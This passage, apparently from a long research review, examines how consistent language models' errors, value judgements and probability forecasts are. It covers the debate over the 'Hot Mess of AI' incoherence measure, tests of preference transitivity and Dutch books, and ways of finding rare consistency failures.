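Tan and colleagues asked short factual questions, which a model can answer in a few words from memory. Hägele and colleagues' hardest questions were those with the longest reasoning. On their easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew, so recurring errors made up a growing share of all errors, as in Tan and colleagues' study. The two studies thus agree where their tasks are most alike, although an obscure trivia question can be hard because it requires rare knowledge.

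Althoubi's experiment overlaps more closely with theirs, because both used Qwen3 models and GPQA questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the 32B model's wrong answers were slightly less alike than the 8B model's, with reasoning on or off. These results are consistent with the claim that errors on hard questions become more random with size, but they don't confirm it, because the differences are small and the larger model's wrong answers were more alike on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on.

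Althoubi's main finding is that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. This seems to conflict more directly with the finding that long reasoning was associated with more random errors. But researchers have changed the amount of reasoning in several ways, with different effects.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on instead of off (Althoubi) | Wrong answers are more alike |
| A larger reasoning budget (Hägele and colleagues) | Error-incoherence is slightly lower in most models |
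| Attempts that happen to run long (Hägele and colleagues) | Error-incoherence is much higher |

Althoubi also cites a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. Letting models reason thus seems to make their answers more repeatable, while unusually long or forced reasoning goes with more variation. A model could show both effects on the same question.

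### Random choices that become fixed

Variation can also arise early in an answer and no longer be visible by the end. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes how a model may give several continuations similar probabilities just before it writes a false statement, then pick one at random. Every later word has to follow from that choice. In an experiment with Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next word rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and halved within one token (a word or part of a word), but disagreement with a stronger reference model lasted longer.

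Someone who reads a single answer would see the model make one mistake and stick to it, but someone who samples many answers might see several different mistakes, each stated just as firmly. The paper also predicts that variance will make up a growing share of error as models grow. This variance is across possible next words rather than complete answers, so the prediction does not directly support the similar finding by Hägele and colleagues.

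One of Althoubi's results fits this account. Althoubi combined six signals, including the probability of the final answer, to predict whether Qwen3-8B was right. A higher probability counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that the model's reasoning commits it to an answer before it writes one, so the probability reflects how firm that commitment is, whether or not the answer is right. In the 32B model, a higher probability counted against the answer in both modes.

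### Repeated prompts and changed prompts

Tan and colleagues and Althoubi repeated each question with the same prompt, so all the variation came from random sampling. In most of their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the example questions at the start of the prompt. Their variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_c[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid c)] + \operatorname{Var}_c(\mathbb{E}[f \mid c]),$$

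where $f$ is the model's answer and $c$ is the set of examples. The first part is the variation among answers to the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts.

Suppose a model always gives the correct answer, A, after five of the ten sets of examples and always answers B after the other five. A researcher who uses only one of the sets that lead to B will see the same error every time, while one who pools all ten sets will find an error-incoherence of 0.5.

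But changed prompts cannot fully explain why the studies differ. Hägele and colleagues left out the examples when they tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on GPQA, and error-incoherence still tended to rise with model size on the hardest questions.

A fixed prompt can also make errors look more repeatable than they are. On multiple-choice questions, a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. Althoubi cites a 2026 test by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement between samples came from the order of the options. That order doesn't explain why reasoning made wrong answers more alike, since Althoubi used the same prompt in both modes.

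When a misleading prompt lowers accuracy, the drop alone doesn't show whether the new errors are random or repeatable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam five times each, with and without a passage designed to mislead them. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%. The type of reasoning made no clear difference to that loss, but it affected how often a model gave the same answer all five times.

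### Criticism of the word "incoherence"

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that *The Hot Mess of AI* does not use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. The paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever makes an error, but it scores as almost completely incoherent because variance accounts for more than 99.9% of its error. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

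In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The original abstract used "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy wording in the team's blog post about the paper but defended the measure. He argued that AI companies work to reduce their models' total error but put little direct pressure on how it divides into bias and variance, so it makes sense to ask what the remaining errors will look like, separately from how many there will be. He agreed that a model that always gives the same answer scores as coherent.

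The objection to the name therefore stands, and the researchers who wrote the paper have largely accepted it. It does not affect the paper's separate figures for variance.

A model that has learned a false fact can make the same mistake every time, so making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't necessarily mean that more of a model's error is variance. Another reader in the same discussion assumed that it does, and so thought the link with difficulty was trivial. A third reader pointed out that acting randomly is the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, so variation is not always a fault. This limits how widely the measure applies, but it doesn't affect questions with one right answer.

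### The dispute about model size

RobertM also objected that the paper emphasised the results that suited its argument. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM counted more experiments in which error-incoherence stayed the same or fell. In Gemma 3, it fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thought the increases in Qwen3 looked like noise. RobertM first made a stronger claim about the results, then softened it after a commenter pointed out exceptions.

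Sohl-Dickstein replied that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments. In his view, error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings, and the third was mixed. But the mixed setting is the one that tested language models on questions. The other two are an experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimiser and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey asked about coherence in roughly the ordinary sense, such as whether an entity pursues a consistent set of goals. It did not measure variance in errors, so it cannot settle how language models' errors change with size.

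RobertM is therefore right that the evidence for a general increase with size is weak. But the Gemma 3 pattern fits the narrower claim about hard questions, since error-incoherence fell on the easier groups and rose on the hardest. It is still unclear whether the rise on the hardest group is large and regular enough to be real. Sohl-Dickstein was cautious on this point, writing in summary that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent on a fixed task, while the link between incoherence and task length is very robust.

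The critics and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about whether the results are evidence about future AI systems that pursue harmful goals. RobertM thought they provide almost none. Sohl-Dickstein trusted measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in small systems have often continued in large ones. Even if he is right about trends in general, this one would have to be clear in today's language models before it could be extended to future systems.

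### The dispute about reasoning length

Another critic argued that the results on reasoning length don't support conclusions about the models themselves. Hard questions tend to require longer reasoning, so their difficulty could explain why long reasoning goes with random errors. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this objection by splitting attempts at the same question at the median reasoning length and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones.

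The critic accepted that the split controls for difficulty but proposed another explanation. On many questions, short plausible arguments may lead to only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

The split cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not decide which attempts would be long. But the correlation remains even if the critic's explanation is right, as the critic acknowledged, so a tester can still look at long attempts to find where answers vary most. The objection matters more for predicting what would happen if models reasoned for longer.

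RobertM's complaint about ratios also applies less to this comparison. When a model chooses one option per attempt, its total error depends only on how often it is wrong, so if two halves are equally accurate, the half with higher error-incoherence must also have more variance. For example, suppose a model's short attempts are always right on one question and always wrong, in the same way, on another, while its long attempts are right half the time on both. Accuracy is 50% in each half, but only the long attempts vary.

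### Whether repeated answers can stand in for related questions

These experiments all measured how answers to the same question vary. None tested whether answers to related questions are consistent with each other, and the two kinds of inconsistency can be very different.

In their 2023 forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues compared rewording a question with repeating it verbatim. They concluded that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations between wordings.

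That figure depends on the method. They asked each wording three times and used the median forecast, which removes some of the randomness, so single answers would probably have varied more. They also published the comparison only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of the questions when the wording changed. If it had also shown gaps that large on 6% of the repeated questions, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, randomness could have accounted for nearly half of those violations. The exact share may therefore not apply to other models, but the experiment shows that repeating the same questions can miss most of a model's inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues also found inconsistency between wordings with random sampling switched off.

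Complement pairs show why one kind of inconsistency cannot stand in for the other. Suppose that a model accepts the true claim with probability $t$ and the false claim with probability $a$, and that the two answers are independent. It contradicts itself when it accepts both or rejects both, so

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = ta + (1-t)(1-a).$$

The table compares this with resampling disagreement, here the chance that two answers to the same claim differ.

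| Accepts true claim | Accepts false claim | Resampling disagreement | Contradiction between the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 82% |

The first three models never change an answer, but the first is always right, the second always contradicts itself and the third always flips. The two rates match in the fourth row, where the model is usually right and occasionally slips. They differ when a model makes the same error most of the time. Resampling disagreement therefore estimates contradictions from occasional slips reasonably well, but contradictions from recurring errors poorly. If errors on hard questions become more repeatable, contradictions between related answers could become either more or less common.

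### Measurements that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by giving the same questions to several sizes of one model, with reasoning on and off. They would need both short factual questions and problems that take long reasoning, sorted by difficulty in advance with the help of an unrelated model. For each question, they should publish how often each answer appeared, so that others can calculate bias, variance and the collision index.

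Researchers could then track how the model's answers to individual questions change as it grows. If it goes from giving the same wrong answer to a hard question every time to giving a mixture of right and wrong answers, its errors are becoming more random because it is partly learning the answers. If it goes from varied answers to one repeated wrong answer, its errors are becoming more repeatable. The share of either kind of error could also rise because the larger model now always gets some questions right, and those questions drop out of the total.

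The test should use several wordings of each question and many samples of each wording, so researchers can separate random variation from sensitivity to the prompt. To test the critic's explanation of reasoning length, they could assign longer and shorter reasoning at random instead of sorting attempts by length afterwards.

Some of this can be done with existing model answers. Althoubi released a record of all 74,944 answers, including their lengths. Researchers could use it to calculate variance for both sizes of Qwen3 and repeat the split by length, although eight attempts per problem leave only four in each half. Hägele and colleagues also released their data, with 30 answers per question from a wider range of model sizes, so researchers could calculate the collision index for the same answers they used for their error-incoherence scores.

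Neither collection can show whether contradictions between related answers follow the same trend. To find out, researchers would have to add related questions, such as the two claims of a complement pair, and ask each one repeatedly at every model size.

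## Whether contradictions are more common where no answer key exists

Questions about values, taste and the future have no answer key when they are asked, but they aren't always difficult. If a model contradicts itself more on moral dilemmas than on simple arithmetic, the cause may be the missing key, or the dilemmas may be harder. To separate these explanations, researchers need to test models on hard questions that have a key and easy ones that don't.

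One argument is that contradictions will last longest where no answer key exists. Training corrects a model's answers only where something rewards or penalises them. A program can check arithmetic or run code, so training can penalise errors there, and contradictions should disappear along with the errors. But if a model says in one conversation that a museum should return a disputed statue, and in the next that the museum should keep it, nothing marks either answer as wrong, so training doesn't make the answers more consistent.

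The lack of correction could also make contradictions less common. A model that judges essays might learn to prefer the longer of any two. Length is a poor guide to quality, but the rule never produces a cycle, because any set of essays can be ordered from longest to shortest. Training with reliable marks would penalise this rule. Without them, the model could keep it, and its judgements would be consistent but often wrong.

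Both arguments depend on whether the model's answers were graded during training, which is not quite the same as whether an answer key exists. Physicists have measured the half-lives of thousands of isotopes, but training may include few questions about them. Conversely, companies can train models on human ratings of answers to moral questions, and those ratings serve as a kind of answer key even where people disagree.

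### Contested and uncontested topics

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that the models they tested, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. They had GPT-4 write the questions and removed unsuitable ones, which left about 8,000, counting rewordings and translations. They measured consistency by how much the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing something changed across wordings, languages, answer formats and related questions on the same topic.

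Part of the gap may come from the way GPT-4 phrased the questions. On American topics in English, "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that said yes to everything would take the same side on nearly every uncontroversial question but often switch sides on the controversial ones. This can't explain a gap between rewordings of one question, because "yes" should mean the same thing in each. Some of the differences between related questions also aren't contradictions, since a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

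The comparison between stages of training fits the first argument less well. Models that had only learned to predict text were about equally consistent on all topics, and more consistent than the chat models built from them. Like the human participants, the chat models were inconsistent on euthanasia and consistent on women's rights. If contradictions on contested topics were left over because nothing had corrected them, the differences between topics should exist before the later training, but they seem to have appeared during it. The measure may overstate the text-prediction models' consistency, though, because a model that gives "support" and "oppose" 50% each on every question scores as perfectly consistent.

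### Making an option better or worse

A newer study, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), tests values in a way that doesn't depend on how closely two questions are related. It started from statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used to study models' preferences. For each statement, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by varying a single property, such as a generator's quality, from poor to excellent. The researchers kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after GPT-5.5 confirmed the order of the steps.

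The models then chose between each version and 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. The model's win rates for the seven versions against one fixed statement form a curve, which passes if it never falls from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7.$$

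The table gives the share of curves that passed, and the share with a statistically clear trend across the steps.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
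| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60% of curves. Earlier studies, by contrast, found fewer preference cycles in more capable models.

When the same models compared two versions of one statement directly, they chose the better version in 91% to 99% of cases. The same statements thus produced few errors in direct comparisons, which effectively have a right answer, but many contradictions in choices between a good generator and an unrelated outcome, which have no right answer. This looks like strong support for the first argument.

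But a curve has six steps, and a single fall makes it fail. If each step were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, GPT-5.4's 41.3% pass rate would mean that about 14% of steps were wrong, compared with 1% of its direct comparisons. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, about 4% of steps would be wrong, compared with 2% of direct comparisons. The direct comparisons also included versions several steps apart, which are easier to distinguish. The contrast is still clear for GPT-5.4 but small for Opus 4.6.

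A curve can also pass because the model's choices don't depend on the property that changes. If a model always chooses the other outcome over all seven generators, the generators' win rate is 0% at every step and never falls. That may be reasonable when the other outcome is much better than any generator, but a crude rule would give the same result. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58% had a clear trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Some of the improvement in the GPT-5.4 family may therefore come from choices that depend less on the quality of the option.

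Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics. With reasoning on, models passed on an average of 89% of curves about life and species, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. However, the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a single badly written ladder could have produced the low figure for religion.

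### Inconsistent choices that are not noise

Some inconsistency could come from a single ranking applied with random slips. A model might prefer tea to coffee overall but pick coffee on one attempt in four. Economists describe such a chooser with a random-utility model, in which each option $i$ has a fixed score $\theta_i$, every choice adds fresh noise $\varepsilon$, and the chooser picks $i$ over $j$ when

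$$\theta_i + \varepsilon_i > \theta_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

A chooser of this kind can contradict itself on single attempts, but its choices must follow a pattern over many attempts. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of attempts on which it picks $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}).$$

If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points.

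Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this to test seven open-weight models. They had each model compare every pair of 50 items many times, in both orders and with four different prompts, and averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items. Because even a chooser with one ranking would show some shortfall in a limited number of attempts, they also simulated 1,000 sets of choices in which the win rate between two items depended only on how far apart they were in the overall ranking. The models' shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, including when they analyzed one prompt and one order at a time.

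On a set of moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A shortfall can also occur without such a cycle. In the example with A, B and C, the majority choices fit one ranking, but their frequencies don't. The test therefore also detects milder inconsistencies that a count of cycles would miss.

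Comparing the four sets of items comes close to separating the effect of difficulty from that of a missing answer key. The populations of American cities (fairly easy) and the half-lives of isotopes (hard) have answer keys, while jokes and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit do not. The table gives the shortfall beyond what noise would produce, in percentage points.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
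|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.67 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.68 | 2.14 | 2.40 | 7.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.41 | 4.14 | 2.75 | 8.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.12 | 3.08 | 1.13 | 3.29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.33 | 7.71 | 5.77 | 9.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 5.51 | 3.79 | 3.93 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | no figure | 1.72 | 8.59 |

Six of the seven models were least consistent on the moral dilemmas, which fits the first argument. Jokes also have no answer key, but five of the six models with a figure for half-lives chose more consistently between jokes than between isotopes, and several models were about as consistent on jokes as on cities. All six were less consistent on half-lives than on populations. Difficulty thus had a steady effect, while the lack of an answer key mattered a great deal for the dilemmas and little for the jokes. The people in the dilemmas differ in age, profession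 and whether they are crossing legally, and a model could easily become inconsistent by weighing these features differently in different comparisons.

Comparisons within two model families give a hint of how this changes with capability, but their results conflict. From Gemma 3 12B to the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B, the shortfall fell by a factor of 2.6 on moral dilemmas, 2.4 on jokes and 2.2 on populations, but only 1.3 on half-lives, the hard subject that has an answer key. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, the shortfall almost vanished on populations, halved on jokes and more than doubled on moral dilemmas, which is the pattern the first argument predicts.

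Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices mix several coherent rankings, which can produce cycles just as majority votes can when every voter is consistent. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted choices between unseen pairs better than one with a single ranking. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the rankings put Denver among the three largest cities, while the most common one put it 41st. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting similar items together could produce the same patterns, so the separate rankings are an interpretation. The evidence against a single ranking with independent noise is stronger.

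Their results also bear on the idea that an uncorrected model settles on a simple rule. On the moral dilemmas, a single ranking best described Gemma 4 31B's choices. Gemma protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals, which resembles the most common ranking among human respondents. On half-lives, three models also fitted a single ranking, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge fall back on one uninformative order. Yet one of the three, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest shortfall on half-lives of any model, so falling back on one ranking doesn't seem to have made its choices regular.

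### Profits from contradictory forecasts

Forecasts lack a key only for a while, so researchers can measure their consistency first and their accuracy later. Paleka and colleagues did this with their measure of inconsistency, the profit that a trader can guarantee. In their example of two rival parties with a 60% chance each, the trader moves both probabilities to 50%. Under the rules of the imaginary market, a trader who moves a probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. One party wins and the other loses, so the trader always earns

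$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx -0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04.$$

Paleka and colleagues compared these profits with the accuracy of forecasts about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for two sets of questions.

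| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (A, B given A, and both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy better than general knowledge did, so it measured more than overall capability. The negation check was much less reliable. On news questions, the forecasters that did worst on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small range of forecasters. They also found that adjusting a model's forecasts for consistency did not reliably make them more accurate.

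Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a stricter test to 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form, such as the return falling in either of the middle two. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

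In one case, a model gave the two middle ranges 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave 81.67% to the return falling in one or the other, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a bet on each part and sells a third of a bet on the whole gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by combining bets on all 14 events. This equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent:

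$$\ell(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i |q_i - p_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's forecast for event $i$. A profit of 0.02 means that at least one forecast has to move by 2 percentage points. The profits in the two studies aren't on the same scale, since the two forecasts of 60% score 0.04 by the earlier formula and 0.10 by this one.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst model, where some forecast typically had to move by about 20 points. None of the newer and more capable models did better than GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but models ranked nearly the same on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes during training, which could have affected their accuracy.

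A forecaster could do well on this test too by simply counting how many of the 60 returns fell in each range and using those proportions as its forecasts. The forecasts would be perfectly coherent even if the forecaster had no insight into the stock. For daily returns they might also be fairly accurate, which would help explain why the two rankings match so well.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, for which no answer key will exist for years. The average profit was 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, between three and four times the figure for the next day. This doesn't establish that contradictions are more common where the answer is further off, because the profit didn't grow between two years and ten, and the questions about distant dates came with longer instructions, such as to assume that the stock would still be on the market.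 In the next-day tests, remarks unrelated to the forecast raised the profit by up to about ten times, so the longer instructions alone could account for the difference.

### Forecasts that a model makes together

Results are much more favourable on Prophet Arena, a test that collects questions from a live prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to check two kinds of consistency in models up to GPT-5. When exactly one of several outcomes had to occur, such as one team winning a championship, the models' probabilities added up to about 100% in 99.3% to 99.6% of cases. When one outcome implied another, as Bitcoin passing \$220,000 implies that it passes \$200,000, the models put the two probabilities in the right order in 90% to 99.9% of cases.

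These checks are more lenient because the first allows a small deviation from 100% and the second tests only the order. The models also had the current market prices, which already fit together fairly well because traders profit from inconsistencies between them. A model that stayed close to the prices would have most of their consistency.

The main reason for the difference is probably that the models in Prophet Arena appear to have forecast all the outcomes of an event in one answer. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared, and the remainder was about the size of rounding error. Averaging several answers to each separate question helped much less, because 95% of the model's answers were the same on all five attempts. The contradictions between separate sessions were therefore mostly stable, and came from answers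 the model never compared.

This weakens the claim that contradictions last because nobody can mark the answers. The model gave coherent forecasts when it saw all the questions together, even though the stock's next return was just as unknown. A model can add up its own probabilities without knowing what will happen, but it can't reconcile an answer with others it gave in a different conversation. That problem also affects questions with an answer key.

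### Bail decisions and AI judges

Some questions without a key produce few contradictions even when the model answers them separately. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues had a language model decide whether to grant suspects bail, and then made changes such as adding a felony to a suspect's record. The model contradicts itself if it grants bail only after the felony is added, since a longer record can't be a reason for release. They found contradictions in only about 5% of these tests, while GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated more than half of their negation checks on forecasts.

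The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model's probability estimate can shift slightly without changing a yes-or-no decision. The bail cases also described each suspect by only a few features, which is probably the main reason for the low rate. With so little information, a model could follow a simple rule, such as refusing bail to anyone with more than two previous offences. It would then never switch from refusing bail to granting it as the record got longer, whether or not the rule predicted reoffending well.

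AI models that judge other models' answers may share such rules. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three people per item rate answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three scales. One scale, whether the answer met the task's requirements, was checkable. The researchers class the other two as subjective, although a reader could check many of the invented claims that count as hallucinations. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' ratings.

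| Scale | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The AI judges agreed with one another more than with people on all three scales. On the checkable scale, their agreement with people was 79% as strong as their agreement with one another, compared with 58% and 68% on the two subjective scales. Without a clear standard, the AI judges seem to have relied more on something they shared with one another but not with people.

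This is only indirect evidence against the view that contradictions are more common in such questions, because it comes from comparing different models, and a judge that agrees with others on average may still contradict itself. The AI judges also agreed with each other less on the subjective scales than on the checkable one, as the people did. The ratings therefore show both a common bias and more scatter, which gives some support to both arguments.

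### What a low violation rate can mean

A model can have a low violation rate on questions without an answer key because it answers well or because it makes the same error throughout. Prophet Arena provides an example that can be checked, because its events have since taken place. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest consistency score of any model, 99.6%, on outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and it put related outcomes in the right order in 98.7% of cases. GPT-5 scored 99.5% and 99.9% on the same two measures. But DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was 0.303, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, while GPT-5's was 0.184. Before the events, nobody could have told from the consistency scores that DeepSeek-R1's forecasts were so poor.

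Errors in forecasts can eventually be seen, but errors in bail decisions can be seen only when a judge releases the suspect, and errors on moral questions may never be. If a model contradicts itself less on such questions, its judgment may have improved, or it may be consistently applying a rule such as preferring the longer essay.

Researchers could get around this by withholding an answer key they have. They could invent a world with many facts and rules, train a model on descriptions of it, and then grade its answers on only half of the subjects. Choosing that half at random would make the two halves about equally difficult. More contradictions on the ungraded subjects would support the first argument. Fewer contradictions and more flips there would mean the model had settled on consistent errors, and the researchers could count those flips because they would know every answer.

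## What a consistency check can reveal under each pattern

A tester without an answer key sees only which checks a model passes or fails. What the tester can infer from the failures depends on where the model makes errors.

### Thinly spread contradictions

Suppose a model fails one check in 10,000, whatever the subject. Each failure exposes a real error but does almost nothing to help a tester find the next one. Finding a failure takes 10,000 checks on average, but a run of that length finds nothing about 37% of the time. A tester needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

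A clean result is just as limited. If the violation rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent checks all pass is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A tester who finds no failures in $n$ checks can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean checks it could still be 0.3%. The bound also holds only for the kind of question in the test, so 1,000 clean checks on European history put no limit on the violation rate in tax law.

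A consistency check can find failures this rare in a chess engine. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in about one position in 10,000 when White and Black swapped places, so Fluri and colleagues found roughly 40 such failures in 400,000 positions. All their experiments on Leela together took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor.

The violation rate also sets a minimum for the error rate, but no maximum. If each check compares two answers and no answer appears in more than one check, every failed check contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so the error rate is at least half the violation rate. A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 means that at least 1 answer in 20,000 is wrong.

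Faulty checks become a bigger problem as real failures get rarer. Fluri and colleagues had language models write paraphrases and then reviewed them by hand, but they acknowledge they may have missed some that changed the meaning. Suppose one check in 1,000 is faulty and raises a false alarm. If the model fails 10% of valid checks, a run of 100,000 gives about 10,000 real failures and 100 false alarms. If it fails one in 10,000, the same run gives about 10 real failures and still 100 false alarms, and a person has to tell them apart.

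### Searching for failures instead of sampling

Fluri and colleagues expect that failures in stronger models may become so rare that only a guided search will find them. They tried one on Leela, which was set to search 1,600 nodes. Their genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept high-scoring boards, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes, such as moving one piece. After at most 20 rounds it started again with new random boards, until it had examined 50,000 boards. The table compares three runs of this search against random sampling.

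| Size of gap | Random boards | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Over 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The first search found nine times as many gaps above 0.75 as random sampling, and the second about 20 times as many. These ratios are rough because random sampling found such gaps in only 0.01% of 50,000 boards, or about five. The searches found fewer small gaps than random sampling did, so the failures they found were worse but not more numerous.

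The search's success also suggests that failing boards tend to have failing neighbours. If severe failures were isolated, a small change to a failing board would usually remove the failure, and the program could not have progressed to worse ones. The 45 or so severe failures from the first search may therefore be variants of a few flaws. The percentages from a search also can't be used as violation rates, because the program was looking for boards that fail.

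Knowledge of a model's internal workings can also guide a search. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only in some cases where the model had already been close to 50%. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

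In an online post about the work, the researchers also suggested that the positions where an engine contradicts itself might show where to look for a strategy that beats it. They have not tested the idea.

### Contradictions gathered in a few subjects

If contradictions cluster, a tester can find many more of them by sampling in two stages. Suppose a tester can run 10,000 checks across ten subjects, and the model fails 1% of checks in one subject and 0.01% in each of the other nine. The tester first runs 400 checks in each subject, then runs the remaining 6,000 in the subject with the most failures.

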